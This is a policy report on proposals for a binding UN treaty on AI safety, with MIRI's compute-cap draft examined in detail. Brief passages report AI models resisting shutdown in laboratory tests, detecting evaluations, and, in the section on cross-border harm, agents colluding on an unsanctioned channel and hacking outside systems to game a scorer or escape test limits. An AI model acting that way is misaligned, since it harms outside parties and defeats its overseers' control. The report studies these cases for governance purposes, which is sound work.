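# A binding UN treaty on AI safety: the proposals, the possible host institutions, and the EU AI Act as a model

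## What is a binding AI safety treaty, and what exists today?

A binding AI safety treaty would be a written agreement under international law in which states accept duties to prevent large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). No such treaty is in force worldwide as of December 2026, and no UN body appears to have opened negotiations on one. But interest has grown quickly. At the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 delegations spoke about AI, up from five four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). In the same week, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, according to Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026).

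The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened an AI convention for signature in 2024, but it is not a UN treaty and its subject is human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The UN itself has a scientific panel that writes reports and a yearly two-day meeting where governments discuss them, but neither can impose duties on states or companies.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

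A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, a rule codified in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. States give that consent in stages. The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change is a useful example because Balakrishnan cited climate agreements as a precedent when he asked whether the world needs a convention on AI (IANS, *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks*, 2026).

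The climate convention began in December 1990, when the General Assembly set up a committee of governments with a mandate to write a treaty. Negotiation took a little over a year. In May 1992 the committee adopted the text, which only made the wording final. Governments then began to sign, many of them at the Rio summit that June. A signature shows that a state intends to join and obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but the treaty's own duties apply only after ratification, the formal act by which a signatory agrees to be bound, usually once its parliament has approved. (In the United States a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate.) The climate convention required fifty ratifications and a further ninety days before it could enter into force, which it did in March 1994.

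On AI safety, governments have not reached the first of these stages.

Even once in force, a treaty would bind AI companies only indirectly, through national law. Each party would promise to license, inspect or restrict the developers on its territory, and would answer to the other parties if it failed to. Private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN's expert body on the subject. The treaty's reach would therefore depend heavily on which states ratified it. Of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, 75% is in the United States and 15% is in China, according to the same report. If both stayed out, a treaty ratified by every other state would cover about a tenth of that computing power.

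### Why a resolution or a standard does not do the same

Most of what governments have agreed about AI so far is soft law, meaning declarations, resolutions, standards and voluntary commitments that guide conduct without legally binding states. UN General Assembly resolutions on AI are soft law because under the UN Charter the Assembly can only make recommendations to member states, though it can run the UN's internal affairs, including its budget and subsidiary bodies.

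The difference shows in the verbs of resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which created the UN's AI bodies. In it, the General Assembly "establishes" a panel and "requires" candidates for it to disclose conflicts of interest, because those are internal matters. It "requests" staff support from the Secretary-General, and it "encourages" states and companies to contribute money.

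A declaration creates no legal duty if the governments behind it did not intend one, however solemn it sounds. A technical standard is also voluntary unless a legislature or a customer insists on it. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, adopted a standard for benchmarking large AI models in March 2025, but developers can ignore it without breaking the law. Standards can still have commercial force. At a Geneva summit in July 2026, Philippe Metzger, who heads the International Electrotechnical Commission, another standards body, said that international standards give a company "access to markets" (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, 2026). At the same summit, the ITU's deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, called binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the present political climate. He is well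 placed to judge, but he spoke two months before Singapore's proposal.

### Framework conventions and protocols

Singapore has in mind a framework convention, a treaty that fixes principles and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. The convention typically sets out a shared aim, establishes a regular conference of the parties and a secretariat, and provides for national reports. A protocol then adds specific duties, such as limits, deadlines or inspections. Each protocol is itself a treaty, so states must ratify it separately.

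Climate diplomacy followed this pattern. The 1992 convention committed states in general terms to dealing with greenhouse gases, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave industrialised countries numerical targets. The United States ratified the convention. It signed the protocol but never ratified it, so it was a full member of the climate regime with no binding target under Kyoto.

A framework convention would let states agree on a forum and on definitions while the science of AI is still unsettled, then add or revise technical rules without renegotiating the whole treaty. But a framework with no protocol obliges states to do very little, and the process can be slow. Almost thirteen years passed between the adoption of the climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol's entry into force in 2005, whereas the Panel's report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI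 systems can complete doubles every four to seven months.

### What "AI safety" covers

Treaty proposals on AI safety mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. This group changes as models improve. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, according to the Panel. A treaty that listed today's frontier models by name would soon cover models that are no longer among the most capable.

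Drafters therefore look for something they can measure, usually training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common estimate multiplies the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) by the number of word fragments in its training text (tokens), and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 475 years to train it, while ten thousand such chips would need about seventeen days.

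Compute appeals to regulators because training on this scale needs a large stock of expensive chips in one or a few places, and a developer can estimate the total before the model exists. But compute doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. The Panel attributes recent progress partly to new training techniques and to extra computation when a model answers. A count of training operations doesn't properly capture either, so any fixed threshold will become outdated.

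Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, is the harm that most clearly separates AI safety from ordinary product regulation. The Panel's report notes that AI systems have violated their safety instructions in laboratory settings to avoid being shut down, and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. Balakrishnan said that anyone who claims absolute control of the kill switch "is fooling you". The laboratory misbehaviour is still some way from a system that nobody can stop, but the tests meant to measure how far are becoming less trustworthy because leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

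States discuss military AI separately from civilian AI. Resolution 79/325 limits the UN's new bodies to the non-military domain, so the Panel's report leaves out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological misuse. States discuss autonomous weapons under the UN's convention on conventional weapons instead. Its 128 parties pledged in November 2026 to develop new rules within two years, according to CNA's *AI arms safety* (2026). Opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia, left open whether those rules will be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The division between military and non-military AI is harder to maintain in practice than in a mandate because the same model can serve both uses.

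AI ethics is a wider field than AI safety, and includes discrimination, privacy, children's welfare and the neglect of most of the world's languages. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The distinction between ethics and safety is unclear, and UN documents generally do not try to define it. The Panel's report, for example, covers loss of control and sexual deepfakes in the same few pages. A treaty would have to specify which harms it covers, because a duty to prevent every harm connected with AI would be too vague for anyone to check compliance.

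### What the UN has built

The current arrangements date from 2023, when Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group that could only give advice. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), called for an independent scientific body and a policy dialogue among governments. In September 2024 member states took up both ideas in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to a General Assembly resolution. The Compact is soft law, meaning that it commits governments politically but not legally to work together on AI. On 26 August 2025 the Assembly set up the scientific body and the dialogue through Resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote.

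The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and the United States and China each have two. The Panel may synthesise existing research, publish one summary report a year as well as thematic briefs, consult outside experts, and brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can tell governments that control methods are unreliable, for example, but has no mandate to advise them to sign a treaty. It also has no power to inspect a laboratory or demand a company's test results.

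That last limit matters because, according to the Panel's preliminary report of 1 July 2026, companies largely evaluate the safety of their own systems, and government experts mostly see the data that developers choose to share. The central problem the Panel identifies is an "evidence dilemma": governments need evidence before they act, but by the time they have it they may be too late. The Panel is cautious about remedies. It found more than 40 types of governance instrument in use but little evidence about which of them work. It describes a balanced approach as one that combines binding legislation with soft law, and calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, states and scientists.

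The text represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, went further in the press release from the United Nations (2026). Science cannot currently guarantee, he said, that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027. (Bengio also chairs a separate assessment with a confusingly similar name, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) and many others, which grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley in England and is not a product of the Panel.)

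The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political half of the arrangement. It meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York, and is open to all governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Participants may compare national rules, share experience and discuss safety, human rights and oversight, but they do not draft law. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes it as a "non-negotiating format" and adds that the UN allotted no new money for it from its regular budget. Each session produces a non-binding written summary by the two co-chairs.

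The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The co-chairs counted more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three scholars on an international law blog, gives 4,200 participants and nearly 170 states. Guterres asked there for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them, as a session co-chair recalled in the United Nations transcript. These are close to what a safety treaty would contain.

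In the written consultations before the Dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the co-chairs' four areas of convergence: the promise of AI for development, the divides in computing power and skills, human rights with particular attention to children, and the need for cooperation. Yet governments differed over human rights. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to them in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, whereas the EU, Australia and Uruguay invoked them expressly. The three scholars thought access to the technology was the theme that could produce commitments. States may well want something on access in return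 for ratifying a safety treaty.

The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* names the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea as its co-chairs. Resolution 79/325 instructs the co-chairs to hold consultations among governments and agree "common understandings" on priority areas for international AI governance. These will still be soft law, but governments will have to agree on shared wording, which they did not have to do at the first session.

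The common understandings then feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The Assembly may then decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue, and on what terms. The review is the only scheduled opportunity to give them "more teeth", as Tony Oweke put it in an interview for Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026). Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, helped create both bodies. By the time of the review, a new Secretary-General will have replaced Guterres, who is stepping down after ten years. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026), Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues consider this change critical for the UN's work on AI.

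Treaty talks don't have to wait for the review. As Oweke pointed out, any member state can bring a resolution to the General Assembly at any time, and a negotiating mandate requires only a resolution. Finding the votes is harder. The Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue by consensus in 2025, but EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that in November 2026 an Assembly committee approved a draft affirming the UN's convening role on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions.

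## What would the main proposals require?

The proposals range from a request that states explore creating a new institution to a fifteen-article draft treaty that would stop companies from training new frontier models. Governments wrote the mildest texts. Researchers and campaigners, who do not need approval from a cabinet or parliament, wrote the ones that contain prohibitions and specific numbers.

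### What governments have asked for

A group of governments led by Finland and Norway issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of Finland's president published on 21 September. Leaders or ministers of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission signed it. The countries included European states such as Germany and Spain, as well as Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China did not sign. The call remains open to other leaders.

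The signatories made three demands. They want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before a model's release and evaluation by independent experts who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise. Their third demand, which bears most directly on a treaty, is for the UN's members to start from the mechanisms they already have and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

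A government that signed has agreed only to "explore" an institution, not to create one, pay for it or obey it. The text contains no treaty duty, and the words "treaty" and "binding" do not appear in it. Some press reports still presented it as a demand for binding rules. Garekar, for example, wrote that it called for "binding international government oversight" of frontier models. The word "mandatory" in the demand on testing may explain this reading, but the signatories did not specify who would make the tests mandatory, and a national law could do that without a treaty. They also did not define a capability threshold, or say who would decide that a model had crossed one and what states would do once they had convened.

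Singapore's prime minister was among the signatories. Five days later his foreign minister, Balakrishnan, named a possible legal form when he told the General Assembly that states should explore every option, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He said it might include rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems can do, and mechanisms to intervene when they misbehave. He also suggested that the world may need an institution to set common technical standards for AI, and gave as examples the ITU and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities. He did not propose a compute threshold or a timetable.

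Balakrishnan said it is "too late to call for a halt" because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies that already have frontier models. Singapore's convention would therefore regulate frontier development while it continued. Its scope could be very wide, since the dangers he listed included loss of control, the misuse of AI to build weapons of mass destruction, and "pervasive political and socio-economic disruption" (Garekar's paraphrase). A convention that covered the last of these would have to deal with employment and elections as well as safety. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common international legal framework for AI in his speech.

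### Red lines

A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that is prohibited outright. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Maria Ressa announced at the General Assembly in September 2025, urged governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and leading AI scientists, signed it at the launch. The organisers were the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which all work on AI safety or policy.

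The call left the list of prohibitions to governments, but the organisers offered examples. Some would ban people from giving AI control over nuclear launch decisions, letting weapons kill without meaningful human control, using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, or passing it off as a human being. Others concern what a system can do by itself or help someone do. They would ban deploying systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction and releasing cyber-attack agents without control over them. They would also ban developing systems that copy or substantially improve themselves without human authorisation, or that their operators cannot shut down at once.

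These prohibitions apply to models of any size, since none of them depends on training compute. That avoids a threshold that goes out of date, but it makes compliance harder to judge in advance. A company can decide not to sell its model for social scoring, but it may learn whether the model can copy itself to another computer only by testing it after much of the training is over. Even then, a model that detects the test may hide the ability.

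With less than four weeks of 2026 left, no international agreement on AI red lines exists, and no UN body appears to be negotiating one. The closest equivalent is the November pledge on autonomous weapons. It covers only one item on the organisers' list and allows two years for the rules, well past the deadline they set.

### Framework conventions with detailed duties

Prohibitions of this sort could form part of a wider treaty. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a 2024 legal analysis by Villalobos and Maas of the Institute for Law & AI, examines how a framework convention on AI should be built, but does not draft a treaty or propose a compute threshold. Villalobos and Maas argue that people who call for new AI institutions seldom think about treaty design and tend to borrow a model such as the IAEA based on a loose analogy.

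They favour a hybrid convention. It would cover a wide range of AI issues in general terms, but where states already agree, it would set detailed duties from the start instead of leaving them to a protocol. They cite the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which regulated transport in detail and left liability for damage to a later protocol. For AI, they suggest that the detailed part could include red lines against highly advanced systems that can plan far ahead, that may be misaligned (pursuing goals their developers did not intend), or that people could easily and widely misuse. Drafters would need to define these terms carefully, because a loosely worded ban on systems that plan far ahead might catch AI agents that companies already sell.

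The other design choices respond to the slowness of the usual two-step process:

- The convention would list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with a deadline for each, so that the parties could not postpone the hard subjects indefinitely.
- An existing or new institution would check compliance from the start. If states would not accept that, the convention could set up a basic system for the conference of the parties to strengthen later without a new protocol.
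- States that complied would gain economically. Parties could make access to their markets conditional on meeting international standards for risk management, or reserve some of the benefits of AI for states that accept the treaty's duties, much as the nuclear non-proliferation regime does with civilian nuclear technology.

Villalobos and Maas want the wide scope because they think that without it, the world could end up with two rival treaties, one among the United States and its allies on model safety, and another, perhaps led by China, that gives developing countries strong rights to share in the benefits of AI. A single convention could cover both subjects, but it would be vaguer, and Villalobos and Maas accept that some governments would treat its minimum duties as all they had to do.

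*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), from the Canadian think tank the Centre for International Governance Innovation, sets out a fuller design. It proposes a deliberately minimal convention and a much more substantial first protocol. The convention would commit states to sharing AI's benefits, reducing its global risks, and making decisions about its future legitimately. It would create a conference of the parties and very little else, because each extra institution would give governments more to negotiate before they could sign. The paper lists nine possible subjects for protocols, including access to AI tools, concentrations of power, AI-driven persuasion and military use, and proposes starting with public safety.

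The proposed safety protocol would place three main duties on states. A state could not allow anyone under its effective control to develop or use an AI system that posed an unacceptable risk to global public safety, unless the international community had authorised it. It would also have to enforce common standards on developers and on the companies that supply computing power, and to cooperate with verification, including monitoring of AI facilities on its territory.

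The protocol would regulate each system according to its assessed risk. Systems with a negligible risk to global safety would face no common restrictions. If the risk was manageable, everyone involved in developing or using the system would need a licence. National authorities could issue the licences under global standards, which might include an outside safety evaluation and enough security to prevent theft of the model. A riskier system that states still considered tolerable could exist only inside a single international laboratory, because competing companies and countries are tempted to cut corners on safety. Nobody could build a system above that level of risk until better methods of control reduced the risk.

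Five bodies would run this arrangement. A political council would set the boundaries between the risk levels and decide on sanctions. A scientific commission would assess which level particular types of system belong to. An agency would write the licensing standards, approve national regulators and monitor states. It could also issue licences itself in countries without their own regulator. The joint laboratory would be the only facility allowed to train systems too risky for a licence. An adjudicator would settle disputes. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose adapting existing organisations where possible and letting a core group of states start before the rest join.

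The protocol does not specify a figure for training compute. The commission would rely on tests of what a system can do, supplemented by indirect measures such as compute, and where scientists disagreed, the council would act on the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. The paper uses nuclear power as an example of how a society decides what risk to tolerate. Regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor core to be below one in 10,000 a year, or about 1% over a century for a single plant. Nuclear engineers can estimate that chance from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data on loss of control, and the paper describes the methods as still in their infancy.

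The same protocol could turn out light or severe, depending on the assessments. Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe both outcomes. If AI advances slowly and control methods improve, national regulators handle nearly everything and the joint laboratory has little to do. If AI advances quickly and control methods do not improve, most of the leading systems move into the laboratory, and even the laboratory refrains from training the most powerful models it could. A parliament would have to ratify the protocol without knowing which outcome would follow. That flexibility is a strength when the science is unsettled, but it could make ratification difficult in a country with a large AI industry.

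### A ban on training above a compute cap

Other proposals write the compute cap into the treaty itself. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) presented an early draft for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. The most detailed version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, would lead to human extinction if built with anything like current techniques.

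The draft exists in two versions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's companion website, assumes a UN-style organisation in which every member has a vote. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a revision published by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in November 2025, puts the United States and China in charge. Both versions set the same compute limits. Each opens by requiring parties not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone else from doing so within their borders, and most of the remaining articles exist to make that duty enforceable.

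**Compute caps (Article IV).** Each party would have to ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ could go ahead under supervision, and smaller ones would need no approval. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that already existed when the treaty took effect. Anyone can download many of these models, and the copies could not be recalled, but the limit might keep people from improving them much.

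The government would have to report a supervised run in advance and provide the training code, an estimate of the compute and supervised access to the training data. In the website's version, the run is approved if the treaty's agency doesn't object within 30 days, although the agency may extend that period repeatedly. The stricter text by Scher and colleagues would require inspectors from both the United States and China to be present at the facility and approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only training techniques from an approved list. Both versions allow exemptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

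The cap is low by industry standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the leading edge in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than its compute, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training. Nobody knows what scale is dangerous either, so they call their numbers best guesses and chose a cap that they expect to be safe with current methods and that leaves some room for progress.

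**Chip registration (Article V).** The draft also controls hardware, to prevent developers from evading the cap by training in secret. It covers any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, widely used Nvidia AI chips that together cost around $500,000 in 2025. Each party would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to locate every such cluster on its territory, bring it into a declared facility and register the type, number and location of the chips. It would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Companies could keep their chips and continue running existing models on them under continuous monitoring.

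The figure of sixteen follows from the training limits. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which Scher and colleagues consider optimistic but realistic, sixteen chips perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ a second. They would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where supervision starts, and two years to reach 10²⁴. An unregistered cluster could therefore evade the reporting duty fairly easily, but would be very slow to break the outright ban. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 10,000 chips is relatively easy to find, but expect finding one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. Checking what the chips are doing is also hard. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that international compute proposals depend on monitoring technology that is not yet ready.

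**Research restrictions (Article VIII).** The draft's most unusual feature is that it restricts research. It does so because any compute cap weakens as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in about 4.2 years (3 to the power of 4.2 is roughly 100), and sixteen unregistered chips could then train it in a week. A single idea can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was equivalent to about two years of progress.

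The parties would therefore also have to restrict research. The website's version covers work that makes frontier models more capable or efficient, training methods that spread a run over many small sites, approaches to AI outside machine learning, and the design of better AI chips. The agency would classify each activity as controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled research, and no party could fund, teach or publish banned research. Scher and colleagues narrowed the scope to research that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification, and they explicitly allow work on specific applications such as drug discovery. They describe restricting research as "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no way to make the cap last without it.

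To enforce these limits, each government would need an agency that stays in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and penalises violations. International officials could interview scientists who used to work on restricted topics and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The website's version would also let them monitor those scientists' employment and whereabouts, but the later text includes only employment.

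**Inspection (Article X).** If credible evidence pointed to a hidden data centre or a prohibited run, a party could request a challenge inspection, a visit to a site that the host state has not declared or does not want to open. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours. No country would face more than twenty such inspections a year unless the governing council changed the limit, and both the host and the requesting state would have to accept the inspectors. The draft would also protect whistleblowers from retaliation and grant them asylum if they need it.

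The two versions differ most on who can order an inspection. The website's draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a fifteen-seat council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats automatically, and a conference of all the parties would elect the other ten. A simple majority of the council could approve an inspection. In the November version, the council initially consists of the United States and China, and both must agree to every inspection, so each could block a visit to its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly compensate for this by giving both countries all the information the technical body collects and by protecting the two countries' own intelligence gathering. The council could also amend the treaty without the consent of the other parties. This might suit the United States and China, but it is hard to see why some 190 other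 states would ratify a treaty that those two could change without them.

**Withdrawal (Article XV).** The treaty would have no end date. A state could leave after twelve months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, a formula taken from arms control treaties. During the notice period it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Leaving would not free it from the ban in practice, because under Article XII parties could take "protective actions" against any state that was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it had ever joined. As a last resort, these include cyber-attacks and military strikes on data centres. The draft treaty bases this on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but a treaty cannot take away the rights of states that have not consented to it.

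Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They outline a gradual route that begins with a joint US-Chinese declaration. Secure communication channels between officials and confidential disclosures about powerful systems would follow, and the ban on large training runs would come later.

### One training run under each proposal

Suppose a company wants to carry out the training run from the previous section's example, with 100 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For each proposal in the table, assume that the company's home state has accepted it and has put it into national law if the proposal calls for that.

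| Proposal | Legal form | What triggers a duty | Main duties | Institution | The company's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish-Norwegian call, September 2026 (President of the Republic of Finland) | Political declaration | Release of a frontier model; undefined "capability thresholds" | Companies test models; states explore an institution | Left for states to explore | Can go ahead; the signatories want tests before release |
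| Singapore's convention, September 2026 (Garekar) | Framework convention, at the stage of an idea | Not specified | Probably testing and limits on autonomous systems | Possibly a new standards body | Can go ahead, probably with tests before deployment |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | International agreement, form left open | A prohibited use or behaviour | States ban and enforce | Not specified | Can go ahead unless the model would cross a red line |
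| Hybrid convention, 2024 (Villalobos and Maas) | Framework convention with some detailed duties | Type or use of the system | Red lines at once, protocols by a deadline | Conference of the parties and a body to check compliance | Can go ahead unless the model is of a prohibited type; protocols could add conditions |
| Convention and safety protocol, 2024 (Cass-Beggs and colleagues) | Framework convention and protocol | Assessed risk to global safety | Licence, confinement to a joint laboratory, or ban | Council, commission, agency, laboratory, adjudicator | Depends on the risk assessment |
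| MIRI's draft, 2025 (Scher and colleagues) | Treaty with fixed limits | 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP; clusters above 16 H100s | Approval or ban, chip registration, research limits | Fifteen-seat council, or a US-Chinese one | Illegal, at six times the cap |

Under MIRI's draft, the company could cut its training text to 1 trillion tokens, which would reduce the run to 6 × 10²³ FLOP. That is below the ban's threshold, but the company would still need approval before starting. To train without approval, it would also have to shrink the model to 1 billion parameters, for a total of 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the company had finished the original model before the treaty took effect, it could keep running that model on monitored chips, but any later training run on the model could use no more than 10²³ FLOP, less than 2% of the compute used to train the original.

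## What are the arguments for and against a binding global treaty?

Supporters of a treaty mostly argue that national law is too limited, because it reaches only the developers and data centres within one country's jurisdiction. Some objections apply to any binding agreement on AI, while others apply only to one that the UN negotiates or runs. A government could accept all the objections to UN involvement and still want a treaty among a few states.

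### Harm crosses borders

A frontier model that fails or falls into the wrong hands in one country can injure people in another, who cannot regulate its developer. The developer's own government can, but has less reason to because part of the harm falls on foreigners. National law alone will therefore protect people too little, so states need duties towards each other. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis, goes further and concludes that international law already obliges states to address the threat.

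The best evidence that models can harm outsiders without anyone intending it comes from a cybersecurity test that OpenAI ran in July 2026. The test involved tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many of the agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

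In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

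Neither METR nor Anthropic says whether the victims were abroad, so these incidents show harm to outsiders, but not necessarily across borders. A case in Britain comes closer, because a government agency there was running an American company's model. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet while the UK AI Security Institute was testing it.

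These incidents were arguably lapses in test security, which a national rule could prevent without a treaty. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. But a national rule protects foreigners only in the countries that adopt it, and foreigners have no way to check whether it is followed. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 records missed the fourth incident, which dated from January, and the company found it only in August. A foreign government with no right to information would probably not have found it sooner.

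This supports a duty to secure tests and report accidents much better than it supports a cap on training. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thinks governments should regulate AI nationally wherever they can. But she told Stokel-Walker in an interview that countries could usefully monitor AI incidents together.

### Developers can move to lenient states

Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to wherever the rules are lighter. Strict safety rules slow a developer's work and raise its costs. The developer can avoid them by training a model in another country, and can still sell access to it over the internet in most others. A state that regulates alone may therefore drive the developer abroad and still be exposed to the risks from its models. A common minimum standard would remove the reason to move.

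Fear of losing an industry can also discourage a government from regulating at all. In 2025 James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that a ban on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as a critic of a country acting alone. Supporters of a treaty can accept his premise and conclude that countries should act together.

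But developers are less mobile than this argument assumes. They need chips, electricity, skilled staff and customers, and most of the largest AI clusters are already in the United States. A government with a large market can also set conditions for any company that wants to sell there, wherever it trains its models. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, asks every country to do this at once and to exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements. He heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence.

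But market access gives a government most of its leverage when a product goes on sale, and Anthropic's incidents occurred in the kind of tests the company runs before release. A country with few customers has little leverage at any stage. The arbitrage argument is therefore more persuasive for small states than for the United States or the EU. It also rests more on incentives than on recorded cases of AI developers leaving a country to escape safety rules.

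### Competitors cannot slow down alone

In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea but offered little detail, Stokel-Walker reports. These companies have reasons to wait for one another. A chapter in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) points out that all three companies' safety policies let them relax their safeguards if competitors do.

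Governments face a similar choice, which a simple model can illustrate. Two countries decide at the same time whether to restrain their developers or let them race. If both restrain them, each country gets a payoff of 3. If only one lets its developers race, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both let them race, each gets 2. These numbers are invented and represent everything a government cares about, including wealth, security and the risk of disaster. The table shows the choice from one country's point of view, first with these payoffs and then with two changes.

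| | Payoff from restraint | Payoff from racing | Racing, with a penalty of 2 | Racing, with shared catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival restrains | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| The rival races | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

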